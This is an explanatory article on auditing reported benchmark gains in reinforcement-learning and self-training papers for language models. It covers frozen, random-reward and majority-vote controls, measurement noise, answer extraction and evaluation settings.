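# Auditing reported gains in alignment and reinforcement-learning papers with frozen, random and spurious-reward controls

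## Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and what a control condition is for

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a question, a checker compares its final answer with the known one, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers use it mostly for mathematics and programming. In a typical paper, they train a model with a new reward or a new variant of the algorithm, report a higher score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), and attribute the gain to that change.

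Auditors use controls to find out how much of a reported gain would have appeared without the component credited for it. A control is a run or measurement that keeps everything the same except that component. The need for controls became hard to ignore after Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raised one model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points with randomly assigned rewards.

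Most of the evidence on these controls comes from mathematics benchmarks and from open-weight models, whose published parameters let outsiders retrain them. The same reasoning applies to papers that train models to be more honest or less harmful, though the numbers may differ.

### One training step

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An example of a grade-school question is how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. The answer is 6.

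The model first writes several answers to this one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Sampling involves chance, so the answers can differ. Suppose they are 6, 8, 12 and 6. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1.

GRPO next turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how well an answer did compared with the rest of its group:

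advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If only one of the four answers had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer would then get an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a right answer is reinforced more strongly when right answers are rare. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the comparison favours no answer.

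Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a lucky guess after muddled reasoning is reinforced as much as a clean solution. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its value when the model wrote the answer, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The cycle then repeats with new questions.

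The advantage formula doesn't refer to the question or its answer. If coin flips had set the rewards and happened to give 1, 0, 0, 1, the advantages would still be +1, −1, −1, +1, and the same four answers would get the same pushes. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the signs separate correct answers from incorrect ones when a checker sets the rewards, but depend only on the coin when a coin sets them.

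Training on coin-toss rewards still changes the model, even though the pushes cancel out on average. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that under random rewards an answer's advantage is symmetric around zero. In any single step, however, most advantages are not zero. With four answers per group, seven groups in eight contain a mix of heads and tails, and the formula in the same paper gives an average absolute advantage of about 0.81. Only an experiment can settle whether the resulting changes are useful.

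### What the scores measure

Papers report results in two main ways. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the benchmark's questions. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems that their model solved in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On a benchmark of just those three, pass@1 would be 36%. With ten attempts per problem the figure rises to 63%, and with a hundred to 80%, since even the hardest problem then falls about four times in ten. Nobody knows such probabilities exactly, so the same paper estimates pass@k by drawing n answers, counting the c correct ones, and computing

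pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible k-answer subsets that contain at least one correct answer.

The two measures can rank models differently. A starting model (the model before the training under study) that gets every question right 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 97%. If training turns it into a model that always solves half the questions and never solves the others, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@10 falls to 50%. Real models show milder versions of this. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) starts from the finding that RLVR raises pass@1, but the starting model catches up with the trained model and overtakes it at large k. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) trace the first observation of this to the development of GRPO. A rise in pass@1 alone therefore does not show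 whether the model learned anything. It may only have become more consistent at producing answers that it could already reach, which researchers call elicitation.

Three mathematics benchmarks come up again and again:

- GSM8K is the easiest. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had human writers produce 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and the cookie question is one of them.
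- MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes seven subjects, five difficulty levels, and final answers in a form that a program can score by exact match. The subset is a by-product of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), whose researchers moved 4,500 of the original test problems into their training set and kept 500, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation.
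- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is harder and much smaller. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) pools three years of it and gets 90 problems, or 30 a year.

The number of questions in a benchmark matters when the reported gains are a few points. A year's AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, while each of the 500 questions in MATH-500 is worth 0.2. If a model answers each question once and gets about half of them right, the standard error of its score is roughly 9 points on AIME and a little over 2 points on MATH-500. GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, so newer models could easily have been trained on their questions and solutions.

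### Why before and after is not enough

Suppose a model scores 50% on MATH-500 before training with a new reward and 70% after. The 20-point gain reflects everything that changed between the two measurements, including the new reward. At least six other changes could have produced some or all of it.

- Measurement noise. A second evaluation of the very same model would give a different score, and a researcher who reports the best of several runs or checkpoints adds luck on top.
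- A badly scored starting model. If the prompt or the settings suit the trained model better, the "before" figure is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in a critique of published gains, argue that a model with supposedly better reasoning should at least beat the starting model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since that costs nothing.
- Answer format. The checker looks for a final answer in a certain place and form. A model that learns to put it there scores higher with no better mathematics.
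- The update itself. Repeatedly reinforcing a model's own samples changes its behaviour, for instance by making it more confident, whatever the rewards were.
- Ability already present. The model could solve the problems but did so unreliably, and many different rewards would have steadied it.
- Leaked questions, or contamination. The model saw the test questions in earlier training, and the new training helps it to recall the answers.

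These causes overlap. For example, an update that carries no information about correctness might bring out an ability or a memorised answer that the model already had. An auditor therefore has to work out, for each comparison, which causes affect both sides equally and so cancel, rather than try to rule out causes one at a time.

### The four conditions

Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, arranges the usual controls in a ladder of four conditions. (Gao uses the word "Spurious" for the majority-vote condition alone. Most researchers use it for any reward with little, no or negative relation to correctness.)

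| Condition | What happens | Rival cause it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The starting model gets no training and goes through the same evaluation as the trained model. | A badly scored starting model, and noise if the auditor repeats the evaluation |
| Random reward | Training runs in full, but a fair coin sets every reward. | The update itself |
| Majority-vote reward | An answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer in its group. | Ability already present, so far as the model's own answers agree on it |
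| True reward | An answer earns 1 if it matches the known correct answer. | None, since this is the run whose gain needs explaining |

Gao's formula splits the total gain into parts by subtracting each condition's result from that of the next. This works only if the runs match in everything else, so all four conditions in Gao's experiments use the same batches of problems and the same schedule of random seeds.

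The frozen control takes little compute and is useful outside mathematics too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming tasks whose tests pass some incorrect programs, and finds that this leak accounts for an 8.37-point gap in training reward. It recommends checking the tests for leaks before training and running the untrained model as a control afterwards; training reward is a poor substitute for either check.

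Mao and colleagues prove that if random rewards are independent of the questions, the answers and the training so far, training would unfold with exactly the same probabilities under any other answer key. Whatever the model gains, it did not learn from the reward which answers were right. This guarantee holds only if no other training decision uses the answer key, a condition that is easy to break. An experimenter who stops a random-reward run at its best test score, or keeps the best of ten runs, breaks it because those choices depend on which answers are correct. The guarantee also fails when wrong answers are rewarded, because identifying them requires knowing the right ones.

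The majority-vote reward, the least intuitive of the four, treats the most common answer in a group as correct. In the first group of answers to the cookie question (6, 8, 12, 6), the most common answer is 6, so the majority-vote rewards are identical to the true ones. If the model instead answers 12, 12, 12, 6, true rewards give advantages of −0.58 for each 12 and +1.73 for the 6, while majority-vote rewards reverse the signs to +0.58 and −1.73. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) says that this reward reinforces agreement within the group whether or not the agreed answer is correct. It helps a model whose most common answer is usually right but can damage one whose most common answer is usually wrong.

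The ladder of four conditions doesn't isolate two of the six rival causes, better formatting and leaked questions. Formatting can improve in any of the trained conditions, so isolating its effect takes a further run that rewards only format. Leaked questions are the bigger gap because all four conditions use the same benchmark, and a model that has memorised it can benefit in every one. Removing that cause takes questions the model can't have seen. This is partly why a surprising control result can leave the cause of a gain in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy rewards in RLVR, still lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations for the gains from random rewards.

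### Nulls and positive controls

A null is the value that a statistic takes when the claimed effect is absent. It is not always zero, though people tend to assume it is. Gao expects the gap between the random and frozen conditions to be about zero because a coin flip carries no information, and in Gao's simulator the gap never exceeds 0.3 points. In the model that Shao and colleagues trained, however, the gap was 21 points. The null therefore has to be measured on the model in question, and that measurement has its own error.

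*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) measures how often a model's most common answer to a problem changes over 20 steps of majority-vote training, using 64 samples per problem. Some answers would change even without training because the samples are new. As a control, the researchers split the 64 samples from step 20 into two halves and count how often the halves disagree. They attribute only changes beyond that rate to training. The halves are smaller than the full set and therefore noisier, so this control probably overstates how often answers change by chance, which makes the estimated effect of training conservative.

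A positive control is a run in which a real effect ought to appear. It guards against concluding that there is no effect when the experiment could not have detected one. Mao and colleagues trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, for 500 steps on synthetic arithmetic problems. At an early checkpoint, random rewards added 0.5 points on average and true rewards added 0.4. The model was too immature to learn the task from either signal, so this result is not evidence that random rewards are useless. At a checkpoint near the end of pre-training (the initial training on a large body of mostly web text), true rewards added 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. The weak result with random rewards is informative here because the same model had plenty of room to improve and did so when given a correct signal.

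## The frozen control: measuring a model that was never trained

Any difference between two evaluations of the same unchanged model is measurement error, and the frozen control shows how large it is. The error is small for an average over several hundred questions, but much larger for claims about which individual problems a model has learned or forgotten. Researchers increasingly make such claims, because an average can rise by five points while the model fails dozens of problems it used to solve.

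*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) audited claims of this kind and found seven measurement failures, each of which would have led to a wrong conclusion. It studies self-training, in which a model writes solutions, a filter keeps some of them, and the model learns to imitate those. Most of the runs are therefore supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, but the filters serve the same purpose as rewards, and the same measurement problems can arise after GRPO training.

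### The experiment

Each run started from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it for three rounds on 256 mathematics problems per round. The researchers used rank-32 LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. The runs differed in which solutions they kept for training:

- STaR, an established self-training method, keeps the model's own solutions when the final answer matches the known one.
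- Majority-vote self-training, here a simplified version of a published reinforcement-learning method, samples eight solutions per problem and keeps those that agree with the most common answer.
- Distillation keeps correct solutions written by gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. It is the positive control, because the solutions bring in knowledge from outside.

Before training and after each round, the researchers drew 128 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. They also took one answer per problem at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding). A frozen copy of Qwen3-8B went through the same pipeline.

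A model can only lose problems it already solves and only gain problems it doesn't, so one benchmark can't show both losses and gains well. Xu and colleagues used three. Qwen3-8B already solved about 170 of their 200 MATH-500 problems, and it was right about 18% of the time on the 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. The third set, which they call the difficulty band, has 1,163 MATH problems that the model had solved in two to six of eight trial attempts. These lie near the boundary between solved and unsolved, where changes are easiest to see.

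### Gains and losses in an unchanged model

Comparing one greedy answer per problem before and after training can show gains and losses even when the model hasn't changed. When Xu and colleagues made this comparison with the frozen copy on MATH-500, it appeared to lose nine problems and gain six, or 1.5 lost for each one gained. Anyone who had trained the model in between could have reported that the training destroyed more than it added. On the difficulty band, 220 of the 1,163 problems (18.9%) changed between right and wrong.

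One of the nine apparent losses is a geometry problem. Two tangents to a circle with centre J meet at H, and the question asks for the sum of the angles at J and H. The two greedy answers are identical for their first 1,523 characters. One then uses the 360-degree angle sum of a quadrilateral and reaches the correct answer, 180. The other assumes an equality that the figure doesn't support and ends at 120. The model's underlying ability on this problem hardly changed, with 72% of its samples correct in the first evaluation and 75% in the second. On one algebra problem, the greedy answer went from wrong to right while the share of correct samples fell from 13% to 2%.

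### Why greedy decoding is not repeatable

Identical prompts often give different answers even with greedy decoding, which doesn't sample randomly, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of additions affects the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ yields 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 yields 0.1.

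A server that runs a language model processes requests in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size. The scores of candidate tokens for one prompt therefore shift slightly with the number of other requests that arrive at the same time. The shift rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines shows that the server gives the same output whenever the whole batch is the same, so the unpredictability comes from the load from other users. This contradicts the popular explanation that parallel processors cause it by finishing in an unpredictable order.

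In one experiment, the company sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in all of them. From the 103rd, 992 texts gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. A test job took 42 seconds with the fixed order, compared with 26 seconds with standard software.

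Hardware has similar effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy varies substantially in BF16, a 16-bit number format, but hardly at all in 32-bit arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that evaluations, automated judges and software tests still rely on greedy decoding as if it were reproducible.

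Xu and colleagues tested the batching explanation. They decoded the 200 MATH-500 problems twice with 64 requests in progress at a time, and 16 verdicts changed between runs. When they sent the requests one at a time, only four (2%) changed, so batching was the main cause. The researchers used a hosted service, so requests from other customers, which they could not control, may explain the remaining changes.

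To fix this, they replace the single answer with the solve rate, which is the share of the 128 samples that are correct. A problem becomes solved when its solve rate reaches 0.59 and unsolved when it drops below 0.41. In between, it keeps its previous status. The two limits are about two standard errors above and below 0.5. The standard error of a proportion is largest at 0.5, where it is √(0.25/128) ≈ 0.044.

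With this rule, the frozen copy shows one loss and no gains on MATH-500. On the difficulty band, its changes fall from 220 to nine, or 0.8%. Some remain partly because a problem has no previous status at the first measurement, so the cut-off there is 0.5. A trained run is measured four times, once before training and once after each round, while a simple frozen comparison is measured twice. When Xu and colleagues also measured the frozen control four times, the typical count on the band rose from four gains and five losses to ten gains and eight losses. A control with fewer measurements than the trained run would have made the effect of training look about twice as large relative to noise.

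### The expansion statistic

A rise in the solve rate, like a rise in pass@1, may reflect only greater reliability. One way to check for new ability is to test the trained model on problems that the starting model never solved. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from high-school competition problems that popular open models had failed in 1,024 attempts. They define the expansion rate as the share of the starting model's unsolved problems that the trained model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. Four models trained with reinforcement learning had rates between 5% and 21%. Two models that had learned from a stronger teacher's solutions reached 59% and 66%.

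Xu and colleagues write the same statistic with two explicit settings, the number of samples k and the number of successes m that a problem needs after training:

expansion rate = (problems with 0 of k correct before and at least m of k correct after) / (problems with 0 of k correct before)

In MATH-Beyond, m is 1, and every solve counts as an expansion. The weakness is that a model with no successes in 128 samples may still have a success rate as high as 2.3%, taking the usual 95% limit. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 28% chance that it fails all 128 samples and the problem counts as unsolved. A second set of 128 samples then has a 72% chance of containing at least one success, which would count as an expansion even though nobody trained the model.

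The frozen copy of Qwen3-8B failed all 128 attempts on 25 AIME problems in its first evaluation. In its second, it solved seven of those problems, an expansion rate of 0.280. A run of majority-vote self-training, which did change the model, reached only 0.143.

One of the seven problems asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The frozen model solved it once in 128 attempts and the distilled model 49 times, but with m = 1 each result counts as one expansion. Xu and colleagues attribute the usual failure to a single error, dividing by 32,767 instead of 32,768. Their printed example of a failed attempt also has the wrong numerator, 30,240 instead of 27,904, so that attempt contained more than one error. The starting model could already produce a full correct solution, but did so very rarely.

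The figure of 0.280 is for AIME at 128 samples and does not apply to MATH-Beyond, where the models had 1,024. The same difficulty remains with more samples, but it affects problems that the model solves more rarely. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% has a 36% chance of going unsolved in 1,024 attempts and then a 64% chance of being solved in the next 1,024. Three of the four reinforcement-learning results in MATH-Beyond amount to between six and eleven problems out of 115, so a second evaluation of the same starting model would help to interpret them. Luck is a much less likely explanation for rates around 60%.

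### A null measured once is an estimate

Each of the frozen model's seven expansions consisted of exactly one correct sample. Requiring two (m = 2) lowers the frozen rate to 0/25, but a positive rate under this rule would not necessarily reflect training.

Xu and colleagues could check this without further experiments. Every training run begins with an evaluation of the starting model, so a study with several runs has already measured that model several times. They had eleven such evaluations on AIME. Pairing each one as "before" with each of the other ten as "after" gives 110 comparisons in which the model has not changed.

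| Correct samples required (m) | Frozen, one comparison | Frozen, all 110 pooled | Majority-vote self-training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.176 | 0.143 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.364 |

(The majority-vote run in this table trained on the AIME questions themselves, without the answers.)

Over all the comparisons, the null for m = 2 is 0.058, with a 95% interval from 0.038 to 0.078, and the highest value for a single pair is 0.136. The earlier null of zero came from one comparison and was due to chance. It would have made the 0.048 for majority-vote self-training look like a small but real expansion, when that result is indistinguishable from no effect under the null from all the comparisons. Stricter thresholds bring the null closer to zero, but the right threshold depends on the benchmark and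 the number of samples. On MATH-500, the null for m = 2 is 0.128.

To find out how many evaluations are enough, the researchers recalculated the null from every subset of their eleven. Subsets of four, about the number a study of three methods and a frozen control would have, gave estimates from 0.022 to 0.098. The subsets had to include at least nine evaluations before all of them came within 0.02 of the full result. Few studies have nine, so a paper should at least print an interval beside its null, as Xu and colleagues recommend.

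Calculating the null instead of measuring it also gives too low a figure here. A standard probability calculation, using each problem's pooled success rate, yields 0.044 for m = 2. This is too low because the calculation assigns a success rate of exactly zero to any problem with no recorded success, which rules out a lucky solve later. For the solve-rate counts on the difficulty band, however, a calculated null came very close to the measured one.

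### The pooled exact test

Xu and colleagues replace the expansion rate with a test that has no success threshold. They first pool the eleven evaluations of the starting model, which gives each AIME problem 11 × 128 = 1,408 samples from before training and every training run the same baseline. Many of the 25 problems that looked unsolved in the first frozen evaluation have occasional successes in the pooled samples. Only ten of the 60 problems have no success in 1,408 attempts, and another twelve have between one and five.

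Next they use Fisher's exact test to compare each problem's 128 samples after training with its pooled baseline. Suppose a problem had no successes before training and two after. If training had no effect, the two correct samples would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 1,536, and the chance that both would land in the final 128 is (128/1,536) × (127/1,535), or about 0.007. That is good evidence of a change, whereas a single correct sample gives 128/1,536, or 0.083, which is weak evidence. The large baseline makes the test sensitive. With only one earlier evaluation of 128 samples and no earlier successes, a problem would need seven successes after training for the test to detect a change.

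A run produces 60 such tests, one per problem. At the usual 5% level, up to three would be positive by chance on average if training had no effect. The researchers therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the detections, at 5%. They sort the 60 p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no bigger than its rank times 0.05/60. That test and all those before it count as detections.

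This procedure could favour a method with many real effects, since the p-value limit rises with the number of detections. The limit was 0.030 for distillation, which had 36 detections, and 0.016 for majority-vote self-training, which had 19. Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a fixed limit of 0.01 for every run. Of the 22 problems with at most five successes in the baseline, distillation still improved 7 to 10, depending on the run, and self-training improved 0 to 2. So the adaptive limit doesn't explain the difference.

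Finally, the researchers checked the test for false detections. They treated one of the eleven frozen evaluations as if it had come after training and tested it against the other ten. They did this for all eleven and got no detections in 660 tests. With only eleven repetitions, the data can't exclude a chance of up to 24% that a frozen evaluation produces at least one detection, although the limit for a single test is about 0.5%. The researchers also found that the eleven evaluations, which ran at different times on a service with varying load, did not differ by more than sampling error would predict.

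### Token caps, small samples and training seeds

The remaining failures have little to do with expansion, and a frozen control alone doesn't catch all of them.

Evaluations normally limit answer length, and an answer that hits the limit counts as wrong because it has no final result. On the difficulty band the limit was 2,048 tokens. Distillation taught the model to write long answers like its teacher's, and after one round the share of cut-off answers had risen from 16.5% to 65.3%. By the end of training the model appeared to have lost 177 problems, more than under either self-training method. But among answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, compared with a rise from 65.5% to 70.2% for STaR. The 84.5% probably overstates how well distillation worked, because answers short enough to fit the limit are likely to come from easier problems. Even so, the losses are not sound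 evidence that distillation was the most destructive method, and the researchers excluded them from their analysis. Recording the share of cut-off answers at each checkpoint exposes the effect of longer answers, which the frozen copy could not show because its style never changed.

Counts of gained and lost problems also need far more data than average scores do, because only problems near the boundary can cross it. Xu and colleagues ran a pilot with 112 problems, which produced 24 crossings and suggested a difference between STaR and majority-vote self-training. They calculated that they would need about 249 crossings per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The full band of 1,163 problems produced 255 crossings for STaR and 233 for majority voting, and they found no significant difference in how the crossings split between gains and losses.

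Then they repeated the training with two more random seeds, which determine chance elements of a run such as the initial values of the LoRA correction and the order of the examples. On 175 problems shared by all the runs, STaR lost 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45 problems for each one it gained. For majority-vote self-training, the figures were 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33. One run would have supported the claim that majority-vote self-training gains more problems than it loses, while the other two would have supported the opposite. The usual error bars, which reflect only the choice of test problems, would have understated the uncertainty by about a factor of three.

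The last example tests a safety concern that some researchers have reported, that self-training makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Under STaR, the refusal rate fell by 10 points in a probe with ten such requests, but the fall disappeared with 50. Three repetitions of the larger probe on the same stored models gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points for majority-vote self-training. The middle result is statistically significant and would have been publishable by itself, even though the models had not changed between repetitions. Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change is smaller than about eleven points, which is roughly the smallest change that 50 requests could reliably detect. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase near the beginning, so the probe would also have missed a shift to polite evasion.

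### What training added

To compare the methods fairly on AIME, the researchers gave each one the same stream of training problems and kept about 250 of its solutions per round (somewhat fewer for STaR, whose stricter filter rejects more). They also added a run that used the majority vote as a reinforcement-learning reward. The table lists how many problems improved according to the pooled exact test, grouped by how often the starting model had solved them. Where three numbers appear, they come from three seeds.

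| Training | Change in AIME score (points) | Never solved before (10) | Solved 1–5 times in 1,408 (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote self-training | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| STaR | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority-vote reward | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Distillation | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 26, 26, 25 |
| Frozen control | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

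Distillation improved 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the starting model rarely or never solved. The self-training runs, including the one with reinforcement learning, improved 0 to 2. Self-training's gains were mostly on problems the model could already solve with some regularity, as expected from elicitation. The distillation result shows that 22 problems and 128 samples were enough to detect an effect. If anything, the distillation count is too low, because between 36% and 46% of its answers hit even the longer AIME limit of 8,192 tokens.

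Distillation may have done better on the rare problems only because it improved performance more on all problems. The researchers tested this with a statistical model that separates each method's general improvement from any extra improvement on the 22 rare problems. Compared with STaR, distillation raised the odds of success on the rare problems by a further factor of about 6.8, beyond its general improvement. Majority-vote self-training did not differ clearly from STaR. The paper describes the self-training results as uniform improvement across problems, which seems slightly too strong because STaR also shows some extra improvement on the rare problems in the same model, though this is much smaller than the difference between distillation and STaR.

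The evidence is inconclusive for the ten problems that the starting model never solved. Distillation improved five of them in at least one run and self-training improved two, a gap that chance would produce about a third of the time (p = 0.35). The paper is also inconsistent about these problems. According to its text, no self-training run got more than one of 128 samples right on any of them, but its results table lists two detections for self-training, and a detection requires at least two correct samples. The data therefore support a claim about problems that the starting model rarely solves, but leave open whether any of the methods enabled the model to solve problems that were truly out of its reach.

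The reinforcement-learning run deserves less weight than the others. On AIME, all three of its seeds collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three rounds respectively. In one seed, the accuracy of the majority vote on the training problems rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between the first and second rounds, while the share of cut-off answers in the evaluation rose from 47% to 96%. Someone watching only the training statistics would have thought the run was healthy. The same method didn't collapse on the difficulty band, where the problems were easier and the answers shorter, so the failure may have come from the settings rather than from the reward.

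### What training removed

On the difficulty band, STaR gained 149 problems and lost 106, while majority-vote self-training gained 145 and lost 88. The matched frozen control typically loses eight. STaR's average score, the number most papers report, rose by 5.6 points in the same run and so does not show these losses.

More than half of the losses under either method are larger than 0.234, the most that any problem's solve rate moved across twenty comparisons of frozen evaluations. In one of these larger losses, the task is to convert 199 to binary and subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones. The model was right in 104 of 128 samples before majority-vote self-training and in 8 after it. The trained model still converts 199 correctly to 11000111, but then counts six ones instead of five. A majority vote can no longer correct the mistake, because the wrong answer is now the most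 common one.

The problems in the band come from MATH's public training set, and Qwen3-8B was almost certainly trained on them originally. Some of the losses may therefore reflect worse recall of memorized answers rather than worse reasoning. AIME 2026 avoids this difficulty because it took place after the model's training data ends, but the model solved only eight problems in the whole AIME set reliably enough to be able to lose them.

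All of the training results come from one model family. The researchers also ran the frozen control on a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and found that 15% of its greedy verdicts on AIME changed between evaluations, but they did not train it. The three rounds of training made about 270 parameter updates, far fewer than published self-training methods use. The training problems were also much easier than AIME, so the model practised mostly on problems it could already solve and had little opportunity to learn to solve harder ones. Longer training, or a method that generates progressively harder problems, might give a different result.

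## Scoring the starting model and the trained model under the same settings

A starting model's score can depend much more on the evaluation settings than the trained model's score does. Two papers report scores on MATH problems for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, and Oat-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), the score rises from 51.7% to 73.5% after training, an apparent gain of 21.8 points. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), it rises from 66.7% to 74.2%, an apparent gain of only 7.5 points. Almost all of the difference between these gains comes from the starting model's scores, which are 15 points apart, while Oat-Zero's differ by 0.7.

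Repeating the frozen control doesn't expose this error. If the settings are poorly suited to the starting model, the second score will be too low as well.

### Prompt, chat template and temperature

A chat template wraps each question in the markers and standing instructions used with chat models. Reinforcement learning trains the model extensively on one template, while a starting model fresh from pre-training may never have learned to respond to it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) compares templates on several pre-trained models. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more reliably with a suitable template, but the Qwen2.5 models did best with no template. Scoring both models with the trained model's template can therefore lower a Qwen starting model's score, even though the settings are identical.

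Auditors can make the same mistake. In the evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, pre-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 3.3% on MATH-500, a version trained with reinforcement learning scores 12.0%, and the developer's instruction-tuned version scores 57.5%. The 3.3% score probably reflects unreadable answers more than weak mathematics. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that 79% of this model's sampled answers could not be parsed under the paper's length limit.

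"The same settings" can mean identical settings or settings that suit each model equally well. Tu and colleagues use one family of prompts and matched decoding settings for every model, while Hochlehnert and colleagues tune the temperature for each model and use the template that suits it. Identical settings show what happens when a user swaps one model for the other and changes nothing else. Tuned settings are the better test of whether training added ability, because they remove gains that a better prompt would have produced without training.

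Temperature could also favour the trained model. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on fewer continuations. On AIME, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports 3.2 distinct openings among 16 responses from a trained model and 15.6 from its starting model. A high temperature might therefore lead the starting model into errors more often. The direct evidence is thin. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1, accuracy changed by up to 15 points. But all nine of their models had already been fine-tuned for reasoning, and higher temperatures generally gave better peak scores.

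### Finding the answer in the text

A program called an extractor has to find a model's answer before a checker can compare it with the key. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response to a multiple-choice science question with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version trained with reinforcement learning put the letter B inside \boxed{}, the LaTeX command that mathematics benchmarks usually use for final answers. Both answers were right, but an extractor that searches only inside \boxed{} misses the first one, so the checker marks it wrong.

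Lyu scored the same stored responses to 500 such questions with several extractors, most of them copied from public code:

| Where the extractor looks | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|
| Only in the box | +30.6 |
| In the box or in an explicit statement in the text (Lyu's own) | +9.8 |
| In the box first, then for any letter in the text | +1.0 |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even the 9.8 is too high, because Lyu's extractor misses some of the starting model's answers that the third one finds.

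Across four 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the public extractors gave an average gain of 22.5 points and Lyu's gave 4.0. So 82% of the larger gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. The share was 77% when other language models read a sample of the responses in place of the extractor, and still 79% when the prompt asked for the box.

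These results don't extend to every kind of gain. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both models boxed nearly all their answers, and the box-only extractors gave almost the same gains as Lyu's. Only one larger pair had a big enough gain to analyse. It had 32 billion parameters and used a different training method, and the share was only 2.1%. Lyu also applied box-first extractors to benchmarks that their developers don't use them for, so 82% is not an estimate of how much published gains are inflated. The concern applies mainly to claims that training on mathematics improved a model's general knowledge or reasoning. Of the 17 published results of that kind in Lyu's survey, at least 13 were scored by extracting answers from generated text. Checking them would require only the stored responses and a second extractor.

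### The output-length cap

Since cut-off answers count as wrong, a model can raise its score just by writing shorter answers. Suppose a starting model finishes half its answers within the limit and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 40%. If training only shortens its answers, so that it finishes 80% of them with the same accuracy, its score rises to 64%.

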